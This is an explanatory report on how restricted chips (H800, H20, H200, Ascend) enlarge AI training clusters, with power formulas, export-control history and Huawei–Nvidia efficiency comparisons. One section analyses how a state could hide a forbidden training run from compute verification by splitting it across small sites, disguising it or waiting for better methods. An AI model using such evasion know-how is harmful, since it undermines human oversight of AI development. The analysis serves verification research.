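# Training AI on older or Chinese-made chips: how much larger the cluster must be, and whether that makes it easier to find

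## What determines the size of a training cluster

A training run for a large AI model consists of weeks or months of arithmetic that thousands of specialised processors carry out together, usually in one data centre. These processors are called accelerators, or AI chips, and the best known are the graphics processors (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which accelerators companies may sell to China. Developers there have used older Nvidia chips, versions that Nvidia weakened to comply with the rules, smuggled chips, and domestic chips such as Huawei's Ascend line. Smuggled chips aside, most of these need more electricity and space than the newest accelerators to do the same amount of arithmetic.

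Export controls could make training clusters easier to find. A developer forced to use worse chips needs a larger cluster (the group of connected accelerators that works on a run) to do the same job, and a larger cluster draws more power and gives off more heat. How much this helps outsiders find it depends on how much larger the cluster gets, how large it would have been anyway, and whether its owner has a reason to hide it.

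### Counting the operations in a run

Training software feeds a model text in small pieces called tokens, measures the error in the model's predictions, and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make it up, to reduce that error. Each round has a forward pass, which produces the predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter. Both consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions, known as floating-point operations (FLOP). The total number of these operations in a run is its training compute.

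*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, estimates the computation needed to train a language model as roughly six operations per training token for each parameter in use. A forward pass takes about two of these and a backward pass about four. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, this gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about 6% below the 4.06 × 10²⁵ given by a detailed count, which allows for the extra work of long texts.

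Training Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took far more computation: around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI computing. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run, and estimated that frontier training compute had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

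What belongs in the total is partly a matter of convention. The EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties on models above a compute threshold. In its guidelines for the Act, the European Commission (2025) counts fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data for the model, including discarded samples, but not evaluations or failed experiments. Generating data is the same kind of work as answering users' questions, and Erben and colleagues note that developers can spread such work over smaller, scattered sites. The operations that have to run on one tightly connected cluster may therefore be far fewer than the legal total.

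A company uses much more compute in total than any single training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs for its released models. The largest data centres also now have more compute than a single run uses. Grok 4 trained on the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators, which matched the world's largest AI data centre in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the largest, Meta's Prometheus, had reached the equivalent of about 760,000 by late May 2026.

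### From chip to building

Accelerators sit in servers, computers that also hold ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Servers sit in metal cabinets called racks. One current Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs, is a little over two metres tall and takes up about half a square metre of floor. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 kilowatts commonly drawn by a rack in an ordinary data centre.

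A data centre that uses Nvidia's GB200 systems needs about 2.44 watts at peak for every watt its GPUs draw. Epoch AI puts the power of the servers at 1.53 times that of the GPUs alone. Management machines and the switches between servers multiply that by 1.14, which gives the IT power, the electricity that servers and networking draw. Cooling, lighting and conversion losses multiply the IT power by about 1.4 at peak, which gives the total facility power.

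The last multiplier varies with the operator. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database assumes 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical figure of about 1.3. Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide uses 1.08 for 2025, based on Google's own efficiency disclosures, but Google's sites are unusually efficient. IT power is the better basis for comparing chips because it doesn't depend on the building's efficiency. Facility power is closer to what an outsider can observe. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat that the site must remove, so a cluster's footprint (its outward size) includes heat and cooling equipment as well as power, racks and floor area.

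### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much that a simple count means little, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's rated compute by that of one H100. Rated compute is the peak number of operations per second on the chip's specification. Two H100-equivalents might be two H100s or a dozen weaker chips.

The H100-equivalent leaves out memory bandwidth (the speed at which data moves between memory and processor), the speed of links between chips, and software, and these omissions matter most for restricted chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a tally by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, counts about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip cut down for China, as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, or 15% each. Yet the H20 has high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than the H100 at running finished models for users. The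 H800, another version for China, counts the same as the H100 even though Nvidia slowed its links to other chips, which training depends on heavily. Two chips with the same peak speed also count equally even if only one has mature programming tools.

The most common mistake in converting between chips is to compare speeds measured in different number formats. A chip can store each number in 16 bits (FP16), 8 bits (FP8) or 4 bits (FP4), and it processes shorter numbers faster. FP8 is typically twice as fast as FP16, according to Erben and colleagues. The H100 fits this pattern, with close to 10¹⁵ operations a second at FP16 and 1.98 × 10¹⁵ at FP8. Dividing a rival chip's FP16 speed by the H100's FP8 speed therefore makes the rival look half as fast as it is and doubles the estimated cluster size. If speed doubles again at FP4, comparing FP4 with FP16 gives an error of a factor of four. Nvidia's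 data sheets also usually quote speeds that assume half the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them, so Epoch AI halves those figures before using them. Epoch AI bases its H100-equivalents on FP8, the format it believes most of the largest training runs now use.

The European Commission and Epoch AI both count an FP8 operation the same as an FP16 operation, so a training run has the same operation count in either format, even though it needs about half as many chips in FP8.

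### Two formulas

The size of a cluster follows from the size of the run by a division:

> Number of chips = operations in the run ÷ (rated compute per chip × utilisation × seconds)

This is the European Commission's formula for estimating training compute, rearranged to give the number of chips. Utilisation is the share of rated compute that the run turns into useful work. It always falls well short of 100%, because chips wait for data to arrive from memory or from other chips, and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models, and Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% for large runs spread over many chips. Anything the H100-equivalent leaves out, such as slow memory, weak links between chips or poor software, enters the formula as lower utilisation.

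Power takes one more step:

> Power = number of chips × power per chip, including its share of the server and network

Suppose a developer uses H100s for a training run the size of Grok 4's, in FP8 at 40% utilisation over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Each chip completes about 6.2 × 10²¹ operations in that time, so the job needs about 81,000 chips. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, which comes to about 1.45 kilowatts per chip once network overhead is included. The cluster's IT power is therefore about 118 megawatts (MW), and the whole facility needs roughly 140 to 165 MW. With the other assumptions unchanged, the IT power would be about 94 MW at 50% utilisation and 157 MW at 30%.

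The same arithmetic for a worse chip gives the power ratio: the power a run needs on a restricted chip, divided by the power for the same run in the same time on a named reference chip. The operations and the seconds appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

> Power ratio = (power per unit of rated compute, restricted ÷ reference) × (utilisation, reference ÷ restricted)

Suppose a hypothetical chip draws as much power as the reference chip but has half its rated compute and reaches 30% utilisation instead of 40%. A cluster of these chips would need 2 × 4/3, or about 2.7, times as much power, which is 315 MW instead of 118 MW. It would also need 2.7 times as many chips, because each draws the same power as the reference chip. If each chip draws less power, the number of chips grows more than the power does. For example, at equal utilisation, a cluster of older chips with a third of the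 compute and 60% of the power draw would need three times as many chips but only 1.8 times the electricity.

A developer can use a smaller cluster by training for longer. A run that takes twice as long needs half the chips and half the power, and uses the same total energy. The example needs about 41,000 H100s and 59 MW over 180 days, or about 20,000 and 29 MW over a year. With a power ratio of 2.7, a developer can keep power at 118 MW by training for 240 days instead of 90. Worse chips therefore strictly require a larger cluster only if the deadline is fixed.

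Deadlines constrain cluster size, though less than one might think. The largest runs usually last two to four months, and Erben and colleagues report a view that none is likely ever to exceed a year. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and expects that developers may add chips instead if runs stop getting longer. The drawback of a slow run is that methods improve while it is under way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken roughly 1,000 two years later. A commercial laboratory in a race may find the delay intolerable, but an actor that mainly wants to reach a fixed capability undetected can benefit from waiting. At that rate,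 eleven months of waiting cancels a power ratio of 2.7, provided the actor has access to the better methods.

### Three kinds of actor

Everything so far applies to any restricted actor, meaning a developer that cannot freely buy the newest accelerators. Far fewer are evaders, who also want their cluster or training run to go unnoticed. Discussions often conflate three actors with quite different reasons for secrecy.

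A Chinese company that trains openly on Chinese-made chips breaks no rule of its own country. Its cluster may be several times larger than an American rival's for the same training run, and it has no reason to hide the size. An observer who finds the cluster can learn something about the company's capacity but won't uncover any wrongdoing.

A buyer of smuggled chips has to hide how it got them, and this secrecy works. ChinaTalk cites a median estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 17,500 to 780,000. But as ChinaTalk points out, smugglers have a strong incentive to carry the best chips, so a cluster built from them has a power ratio near 1 and is no larger than a lawful one. The data centre can also be in plain view without revealing that its chips were smuggled. When Epoch AI does not know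 which chips a site holds, it works out the power from the cooling equipment and infers the chip type from the owner's known purchases, which do not include smuggled chips.

The third actor is a party that hides a training run forbidden by an international agreement. Scher and Thiergart consider future agreements that would cap the size of runs, with a well-resourced state as the likely violator. Only this actor needs to hide the cluster itself, and even it may not need to if it can disguise the forbidden run as permitted work at a site it has declared. The argument about detection therefore applies mainly to this case, and most strongly when the violator has to use restricted chips.

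Epoch AI holds that power and cooling make very large data centres hard to conceal. Scher and Thiergart agree that 100,000 H100s in one place would probably be discovered, but they expect a state to split them into, for example, twenty sites of 5,000 chips that train together over long-distance links. Each site would need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. A power ratio of 2.7 would raise that to 16 MW, still far below 100 MW, the level under which Epoch AI says its searches may miss many sites. The same ratio would add nearly 200 MW to the single cluster in the example, which already needed more than 100 MW.

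## Which chips a restricted actor can obtain

A developer's power ratio depends first on which chips it can get. For Chinese developers, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides much of this. The bureau has revised its rules on AI chips several times since October 2022, and each version restricts a few measurable properties of a chip. Nvidia responded to the early versions by reducing only the restricted properties, so the size of a cluster built from legally bought chips came to depend on which properties the rules restricted.

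### Link speed and computing power

The first of these rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip met both of two thresholds. Its connections to other chips, excluding memory, had to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second in total, and its computing power had to score at least 4,800. The score was the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. This put all number formats on one scale, so 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both scored 4,800. Exporters had to use the highest speed the manufacturer claimed, without counting any gain from skipping zeros. For most licence applications, the bureau's default was to refuse.

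Nvidia's A100, its leading data centre chip from 2020, barely reached both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion operations a second at FP16, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its links carry 600 gigabytes a second. Its successor, the H100, scores about 15,800. Since a chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds, Nvidia could avoid the rule by bringing a chip below either one. It cut the H100's link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, left its computing speed unchanged, and sold the result in China as the H800.

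This restriction had only a mild effect on cluster size. An H800 has the same rated compute as an H100 and draws about the same power, so the first factor in the power ratio is 1. The H800's slower links can affect the ratio only by lowering utilisation. If utilisation fell from 40% to 35%, the ratio would be 1.14, and the 118 MW cluster in the earlier example would need about 135 MW. Cooling and conversion losses vary by more than that between operators. Chinese companies could buy H800s for nearly seven months before the United States blocked them, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wanted stricter controls. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and their successor, the H20.

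The bureau closed the gap in October 2023. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), a law firm's summary, lists two limits that replaced the link-speed test. One is the old limit of 4,800 on a score the bureau now calls total processing performance (TPP). The other is on performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Officials added the density limit because they expected buyers to get round a limit on each chip by building large clusters of smaller, weaker ones.

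In a reply to a commenter in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials wrote that they had retained the limit on transfer rate, or link speed. This is probably a mistake, because the H800 would have stayed legal if the controls still covered only chips with fast links.

Under the new thresholds for weaker chips, as reported by the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, a chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 was controlled if its density was 1.6 or more, and one with a TPP of at least 1,600 if its density was 3.2 or more. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 would therefore need more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon to avoid control. Epoch AI estimates that the largest die, or single piece of silicon, a factory can make is about 850 square millimetres, so a TPP of 2,400 became the practical ceiling for an uncontrolled chip with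 one die.

Nvidia's next model for China, the H20, has a TPP a little under the 2,400 threshold, or 15% of an H100's. At that TPP, it needs at least 740 square millimetres of silicon to keep its performance density below 3.2. Nvidia used a die as large as the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, with most of the arithmetic capacity missing. Because the rules no longer tested link speed, Nvidia could restore the H100's full link speed in the H20.

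Training on H20s therefore takes a much larger cluster. Matching the rated compute of one H100 takes six or seven H20s, and each draws more than half as much power as an H100, so the cluster needs several times as much power. However, IFP puts the H20 about 20% ahead of the H100 at inference, which means running a model and depends more on memory than on arithmetic. Developers now do a lot of inference while they are making a model, to generate synthetic training data and to run the model on practice tasks. That part of the work takes fewer H20s than H100s.

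### Memory, and then whole data centres

Accelerators keep their data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. In December 2024 the bureau put a new control on HBM (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). The control hurt Huawei, which has to buy memory for the chips it designs. It did not restrict memory that Nvidia had already attached to an H20, and in 2025 IFP proposed adding memory bandwidth to the properties that determine whether a chip needs a licence.

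At that point ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion. IFP argued that the US government could stop the sale without a new rule, because an existing one barred exporters from supplying even uncontrolled chips for a Chinese "supercomputer" above a set size. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach that size, so the buyers could comply only by spreading the order over some 500 data centres, each with the rated compute of about 400 H100s. IFP thought this implausible, since AI data centres gain so much from scale. Shortly afterwards, Nvidia disclosed that the government had objected to the exports on these grounds. Because the rule caps the size of each site, it also gives buyers a reason to split a cluster into smaller sites, which are harder to find.

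In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened the controls and made memory bandwidth a formal limit. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bureau names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. It does arithmetic at the same speed, so its TPP is also about 15,800, and a cluster of H200s is no larger than a cluster of H100s with the same rated compute. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips still exceed the limits. The B300, for example, performs 13.5 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 54,000, and its memory bandwidth is 8,000 gigabytes a second.

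An exporter must meet a long list of conditions to get a case-by-case review:

- American customers must not wait longer for chips because of the sale.
- Exports of a chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.
- The applicant must describe the physical security of the receiving site and list any remote users from China and a few other countries.

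Under the half-of-US-sales condition, a model that Nvidia made only for China would have no American sales and so a quota of zero. The bureau does not spell out this consequence, which leaves little room for another China-only chip like the H20.

In theory, the US government also learns from these applications who runs each licensed cluster, but they can contain little information about the buyer. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a *New York Times* investigation of New Matrix, a company near Beijing that the Commerce Department had cleared to buy H200s. Reporters found the building it had listed empty, and two analysts suspected that New Matrix was a front for companies with ties to a restricted investment firm.

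On 16 November 2026, the bureau released its latest rule, which sets a limit for each data centre instead of each chip. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers will need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. This closes off much of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The new rule also requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide rationing scheme from January 2025 that was never enforced. According to the National Law Review, the new rule was expected to take effect on publication, scheduled for 19 November. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a conversion of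 12 million TPP to about 750 H100s or H200s. A cluster of that size draws only about 1 MW of IT power, far too little to notice from outside, so enforcement will depend on suppliers checking who their customers are.

### The H200 between Washington and Beijing

Few H200s had been exported to China by mid-July 2026, despite permission to sell them there. On 14 July, six months after the January rule, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress, "There have been minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His description covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

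By then, Chinese import controls were as much of an obstacle as American export controls. In August China approved the first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, under import licences that it grants case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

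Sales then picked up and stopped again. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which draws on Reuters, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. In November the company said it was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast, but gave no reason. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, enough for a cluster of roughly 15 MW. Around 600,000 more were held up in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

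The last two figures are hard to reconcile with the sales. A total of $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of what such a chip costs. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sold, or the estimate of how many are stored is too high. If the estimate is right, Beijing is holding back hardware with about two-thirds of the rated compute that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. It could release the chips at any time, which would bring the power ratio of its largest companies down towards 1.

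Beijing has also discouraged the use of foreign chips other than the H200. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips they had already installed or cancel plans to buy them. Private companies have had more freedom to use foreign chips, within the limits of the import approvals.

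Detection matters most when a state hides a training run in breach of an agreement. If the state follows its own instructions, it will use Huawei's chips and need a larger cluster than it would with H200s. But the instructions are meant to build up a domestic industry, and the government could exempt a secret project.

### Five sources of supply

A restricted actor in late 2026 can use five kinds of hardware: chips it bought before the rules took effect, models that Nvidia weakened for China, licensed chips, smuggled chips and domestic chips. The table compares examples with the H100 by TPP, except that the Blackwell figure is a cautious minimum for training in FP8. The last column assumes equal utilisation, which makes chips with slow links or immature software look better than they are.

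| Source | Example | Main difference from the H100 | Rated compute (H100 = 1) | Chips to match 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought before the rules | A100 | Less arithmetic, no FP8 | 0.3 | about 320,000 |
| Weakened for China | H800 | Slower links | 1 | 100,000 |
| Weakened for China | H20 | Far less arithmetic, faster memory | 0.15 | about 670,000 |
| Licensed | H200 | More and faster memory | 1 | 100,000 |
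| Smuggled | Blackwell, such as the B300 | More of everything | over 2 | under 50,000 |
| Domestic | Ascend 910C | Weaker software, no FP8 | 0.8 | about 125,000 |
| Domestic | Ascend 950DT | Less arithmetic, weaker software | 0.5 | about 200,000 |

The A100 has no FP8 mode, so it compares worse with the H100 than the table suggests when the H100 cluster trains in FP8. The A100 cluster must then do the same operations at its FP16 speed, which makes each A100 worth only about 0.16 of an H100. A restricted actor also cannot legally buy more A100s, and the oldest are about six years old. It might still use them for a hidden run because it already owns them, and buying them before October 2022 broke no rule and drew no attention.

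Smuggled chips are at the other end of the table. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to a scheme that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, using false papers to disguise the goods. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 accelerators, a small share of the Center for a New American Security's median estimate of 140,000 smuggled in 2024. Scher and Thiergart assign about the same number to each of their twenty hidden sites, so one such network could equip one site, with no penalty in power.

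### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei's Ascend line is the main domestic alternative, though it has depended heavily on foreign parts.

| Chip | Date | Rated compute (10¹⁵ operations a second) | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | about 2023 | 0.3 to 0.4 at FP16 | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| 910C | 2025 | about 0.8 at FP16 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| 950PR | early 2026 | 1 at FP8 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
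| 950DT | due in late 2026 | 1 at FP8 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |

Each 910C contains two dies like the 910B's. Many of those dies came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips, although US rules should have prevented the sale. IFP reports that Huawei bought more than two million of them through shell companies, enough for about a million 910Cs. US officials were considering fining TSMC about $1 billion. Huawei also used foreign memory. Epoch AI cites a teardown of a 910C that found high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the South Korean makers Samsung and SK Hynix. The US plan to control HBM leaked nearly six months before the December 2024 rule, and IFP estimates that Huawei stockpiled a year's supply in that time. Epoch AI's model projects that Huawei will use up the last of these foreign dies and memory in 2026.

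The 950, Huawei's chip for the period after the stockpile, is smaller. Each 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and each 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI's explanation is yield, the share of dies that come out of the factory in working order. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, whose process is less mature than TSMC's. Defects fall more or less evenly across a wafer, the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts its dies, so a large die is more likely to contain one. The standard approximation is

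> Yield = e^(−defects per unit area × die area)

Suppose a factory has 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a figure chosen only for illustration. The yield is then about 26% for a die of 665 square millimetres and 45% for one of 400. Ignoring waste at the edges, a standard wafer gives about 28 good large dies or 79 good small ones, so the small dies provide 70% more working silicon in total. A company short of manufacturing capacity therefore has a clear reason to make the smaller die, but a developer then has to install more chips in the data centre.

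How many more chips are needed again depends on the number format. Measured by TPP, the 950 is weaker than the 910C, at 0.5 of an H100 compared with 0.8. But the 950 has an FP8 mode, which the 910C, like the A100, lacks. In a run that uses FP8 throughout, a 950 does 1 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and a 910C about 0.8 × 10¹⁵, compared with 1.98 × 10¹⁵ for an H100, so it takes about two 950s to replace an H100.

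The two versions of the 950 use the same compute die but different memory. Huawei began mass production of the 950PR in early 2026, when CXMT, China's largest memory maker, could produce very little HBM. Epoch AI infers from a purported photograph and from the chip's bandwidth that the 950PR uses a cheaper and slower type of memory. Huawei intends it for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's input. Prefill needs a lot of computation but less memory bandwidth. The 950DT uses the scarce HBM and has about as much bandwidth as an H100, so it is more likely than the 950PR to be used for training.

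Huawei plans to double performance with the 960 and again with the 970, which is due in late 2028 with 14.4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. On that schedule, a 970 would have the FP8 speed of about two H100s, six years after the H100 began shipping. Epoch AI expects SMIC to increase transistor density by only about 20% over that period, so most of the fourfold gain must come from larger dies or more dies per package. A package with several times as much silicon will probably also draw much more power. If so, the roadmap will cut the number of chips a Chinese cluster needs much more than the power it needs. Huawei has announced a 980 to follow, and it does not expect to ship an Ascend with its LogicFolding technique until 2030. LogicFolding stacks layers of logic to get around the limits of SMIC's process.

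In May 2025 the bureau also warned that the makers of certain advanced Chinese chips had probably needed an American licence to design and produce them, because they relied on US technology. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that anyone who used such a chip without authorisation could face criminal penalties. This threat does little to deter Chinese companies at home, but it gives companies elsewhere a strong reason to avoid Ascend chips, so large Ascend clusters are likely to be in China.

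## Electricity needed for the same rated compute

An analyst needs the power draw of the whole system to convert a number of chips into megawatts. Manufacturers publish rated compute for nearly every accelerator, but system power for only some. The fullest public comparison is between a Huawei system built from Ascend 910C chips and its main Nvidia competitor.

### Huawei's pod and Nvidia's rack

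Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks so that they work as one large machine. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 does the same with 72 Blackwell GPUs in a single rack. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports estimates for both systems by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. The compute figures are in BF16, a 16-bit format that runs at the same speed as FP16 on these chips, and exclude any speedup from skipping zeros.

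| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Rated compute (10¹⁵ operations a second) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| System power, with networking (kW) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |
| H100-equivalents (arithmetic) | 303 | 182 | 1.7 |
| kW per H100-equivalent (arithmetic) | 1.84 | 0.80 | 2.3 |

An H100 performs 0.989 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in this format, so the Huawei pod is equivalent to 303 H100s and the Nvidia rack to 182. The pod draws 1.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and the rack draws 0.80. At equal utilisation, the 910C therefore needs 2.3 times as much power as the GB200 for the same compute.

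The Nvidia figure of 145 kW is close to an independent estimate. SemiAnalysis lists a 1,200-watt version of the Blackwell chip. If each GPU in the rack draws that much, Epoch AI's multipliers for the rest of the server and the network give about 151 kW, which is about 4% higher.

The Huawei figure has less support. Heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* gives about 560 kW, but it also relies on SemiAnalysis. SiliconANGLE (2025) attributes the 559 kW to Huawei itself. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Can Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 Outpace Nvidia's GB200?* repeats the SemiAnalysis work but puts the pod at "close to 500 kW". It still reports 2.3 times the energy per operation, although 500 kW would make the ratio about 2.1. The many articles that repeat 2.3 therefore amount to one estimate, and none reports measured power use.

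### Why the same firm also gives 2.5 and 2.6

SemiAnalysis published the comparison in April 2025. The subtitle of *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts the Huawei system at 2.6 times fewer operations per watt. The article's text gives 2.5, and the table that Tom's Hardware reproduces gives 2.3.

The difference almost certainly comes from the power estimate. Patel and colleagues write that the pod draws 4.1 times as much power as the GB200 rack, while the table has 3.9. Dividing 4.1 by the compute ratio of 1.67 gives 2.5. Dividing it by the memory ratios also reproduces their other two comparisons, 1.9 times the power per unit of memory bandwidth (1.8 in the table) and 1.2 times per unit of memory capacity (1.1 in the table). All three figures are higher than in the table, as they would be if only the power estimate had changed between drafts. A multiple of 4.1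 would result from either a pod drawing about 595 kW or an Nvidia rack drawing about 136 kW.

By the same arithmetic, a ratio of 2.6 would require the pod to draw 4.3 times as much power as the rack, which means a pod of about 630 kW or a rack of about 129 kW. The 2.6 figure is probably left over from another version of the estimate. The calculations below use 2.3 because it is the only one of the three ratios supported by both power figures. Using 2.6 would raise the estimated power of a Huawei cluster by about an eighth.

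### Where the extra power goes

The CloudMatrix draws 1.46 kW for each 910C, against 2.01 kW for each Blackwell GPU in the Nvidia rack. That is 72% as much power per chip, but a 910C delivers only 31% as much rated compute, so the CloudMatrix needs 2.3 times as much power for the same rated compute (0.72 ÷ 0.31).

Much of this difference comes from the manufacturing process. A transistor uses energy each time it switches, roughly in proportion to its electrical capacitance and to the square of the voltage. Newer processes reduce both capacitance and voltage. Huawei's 910C uses 7-nanometre dies, while Nvidia's Blackwell comes from a later process. Nvidia has also improved the design. According to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, the B100, an early Blackwell chip, does 77% more 16-bit operations a second than the H100 while drawing the same 700 watts.

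Huawei's specifications suggest that its chips gained little energy efficiency between the original Ascend 910 and the 910C. A Huawei server with eight of the original chips delivers 2.56 × 10¹⁵ FP16 operations a second on 5.6 kW, or 0.7 kW per chip (Huawei, 2021). The CloudMatrix, whose 910C chips each contain two dies, draws 0.73 kW per die, including the power for its much larger network. It uses only about 15% less power per operation than the older server.

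Using many weak chips also increases electricity use because every accelerator needs its share of the rest of the server. In an H100 server, the eight GPUs account for 5.6 kW of the 10.2 kW total, so 4.6 kW goes to everything else. A stronger chip spreads that overhead over more computation.

Optical links also add to the pod's power use. Nvidia connects the GPUs within its rack with copper, which works over short distances and uses little power. Huawei's 384 chips fill several racks, so it uses optical transceivers, small modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. The pod has 6,912 of them, or 18 per chip. The subtitle of the SemiAnalysis article gives 14 per chip, which matches the 5,376 modules that connect the chips within the pod; the other 1,536 lead out of it.

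Architects' Tech Alliance gives about 6.5 watts for each optical module. At that rate, all 6,912 would draw 45 kW, or 8% of the pod's power. Leaving them out would reduce the power ratio only from 2.3 to 2.1. The switches at the other end of the links add to the optics' power use. Lambda, an American cloud company, gives 7.0 kW for a standard large optical switch and 3.95 kW for one with the optics built in. Even so, the optics explain much less of the power gap than the chips do.

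Huawei chose to accept the higher power use. Patel and colleagues point out that Nvidia announced a similar system in 2022, with optical links joining 256 H100s, and dropped it because it cost too much, used too much power and was too unreliable. They argue that the trade-off suits China, which is short of advanced silicon but has plenty of electricity, having added as much generating capacity since about 2011 as the whole US grid has.

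### Power per H100-equivalent, chip by chip

Power figures for different chips are comparable only if they cover the same equipment. *It's Getting Hot In Here*, an editorial by the chip analyst Gwennap, gives 700 watts for an H100 and 400 to 500 watts for an A100, counting only the chip. The H100 server's 10.2 kW, which Power Atlas' *PART X Data Center Specific* also lists, comes to 1.28 kW per GPU, or 1.45 kW with Epoch AI's allowance for the network.

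The system figures for the A100 and the H20 are estimated from chip power, using two assumptions that give a low and a high figure. If the rest of the server and the network shrink in proportion to the chip's power, an A100 needs at least 0.83 kW in total. If the rest stays as large as in an H100 server, it needs up to 1.23 kW. The H20 estimate starts from 350 watts, half the power of an H100. The chip draws more than that, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

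Huawei lists a liquid-cooled cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DT chips at about 100 kW, with 58.8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at FP8 and 31.1 × 10¹⁵ at FP16. It lists an air-cooled server with eight of the same chips at a maximum of 14.5 kW, with 6.43 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at FP8 and 3.40 × 10¹⁵ at FP16.

NVIDIA lists a maximum of 227 kW for a rack of 72 Vera Rubin GPUs, the successors to Blackwell. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster touting 1 FP4 ZettaFLOPS performance* gives the rack's rated compute as 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at FP8. Lambda lists 1,400 watts for the GPU in the GB300, the later Blackwell model.

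The table converts all of these into kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Each value is calculated from a source's power and compute figures, and "est." marks values that also depend on an assumption.

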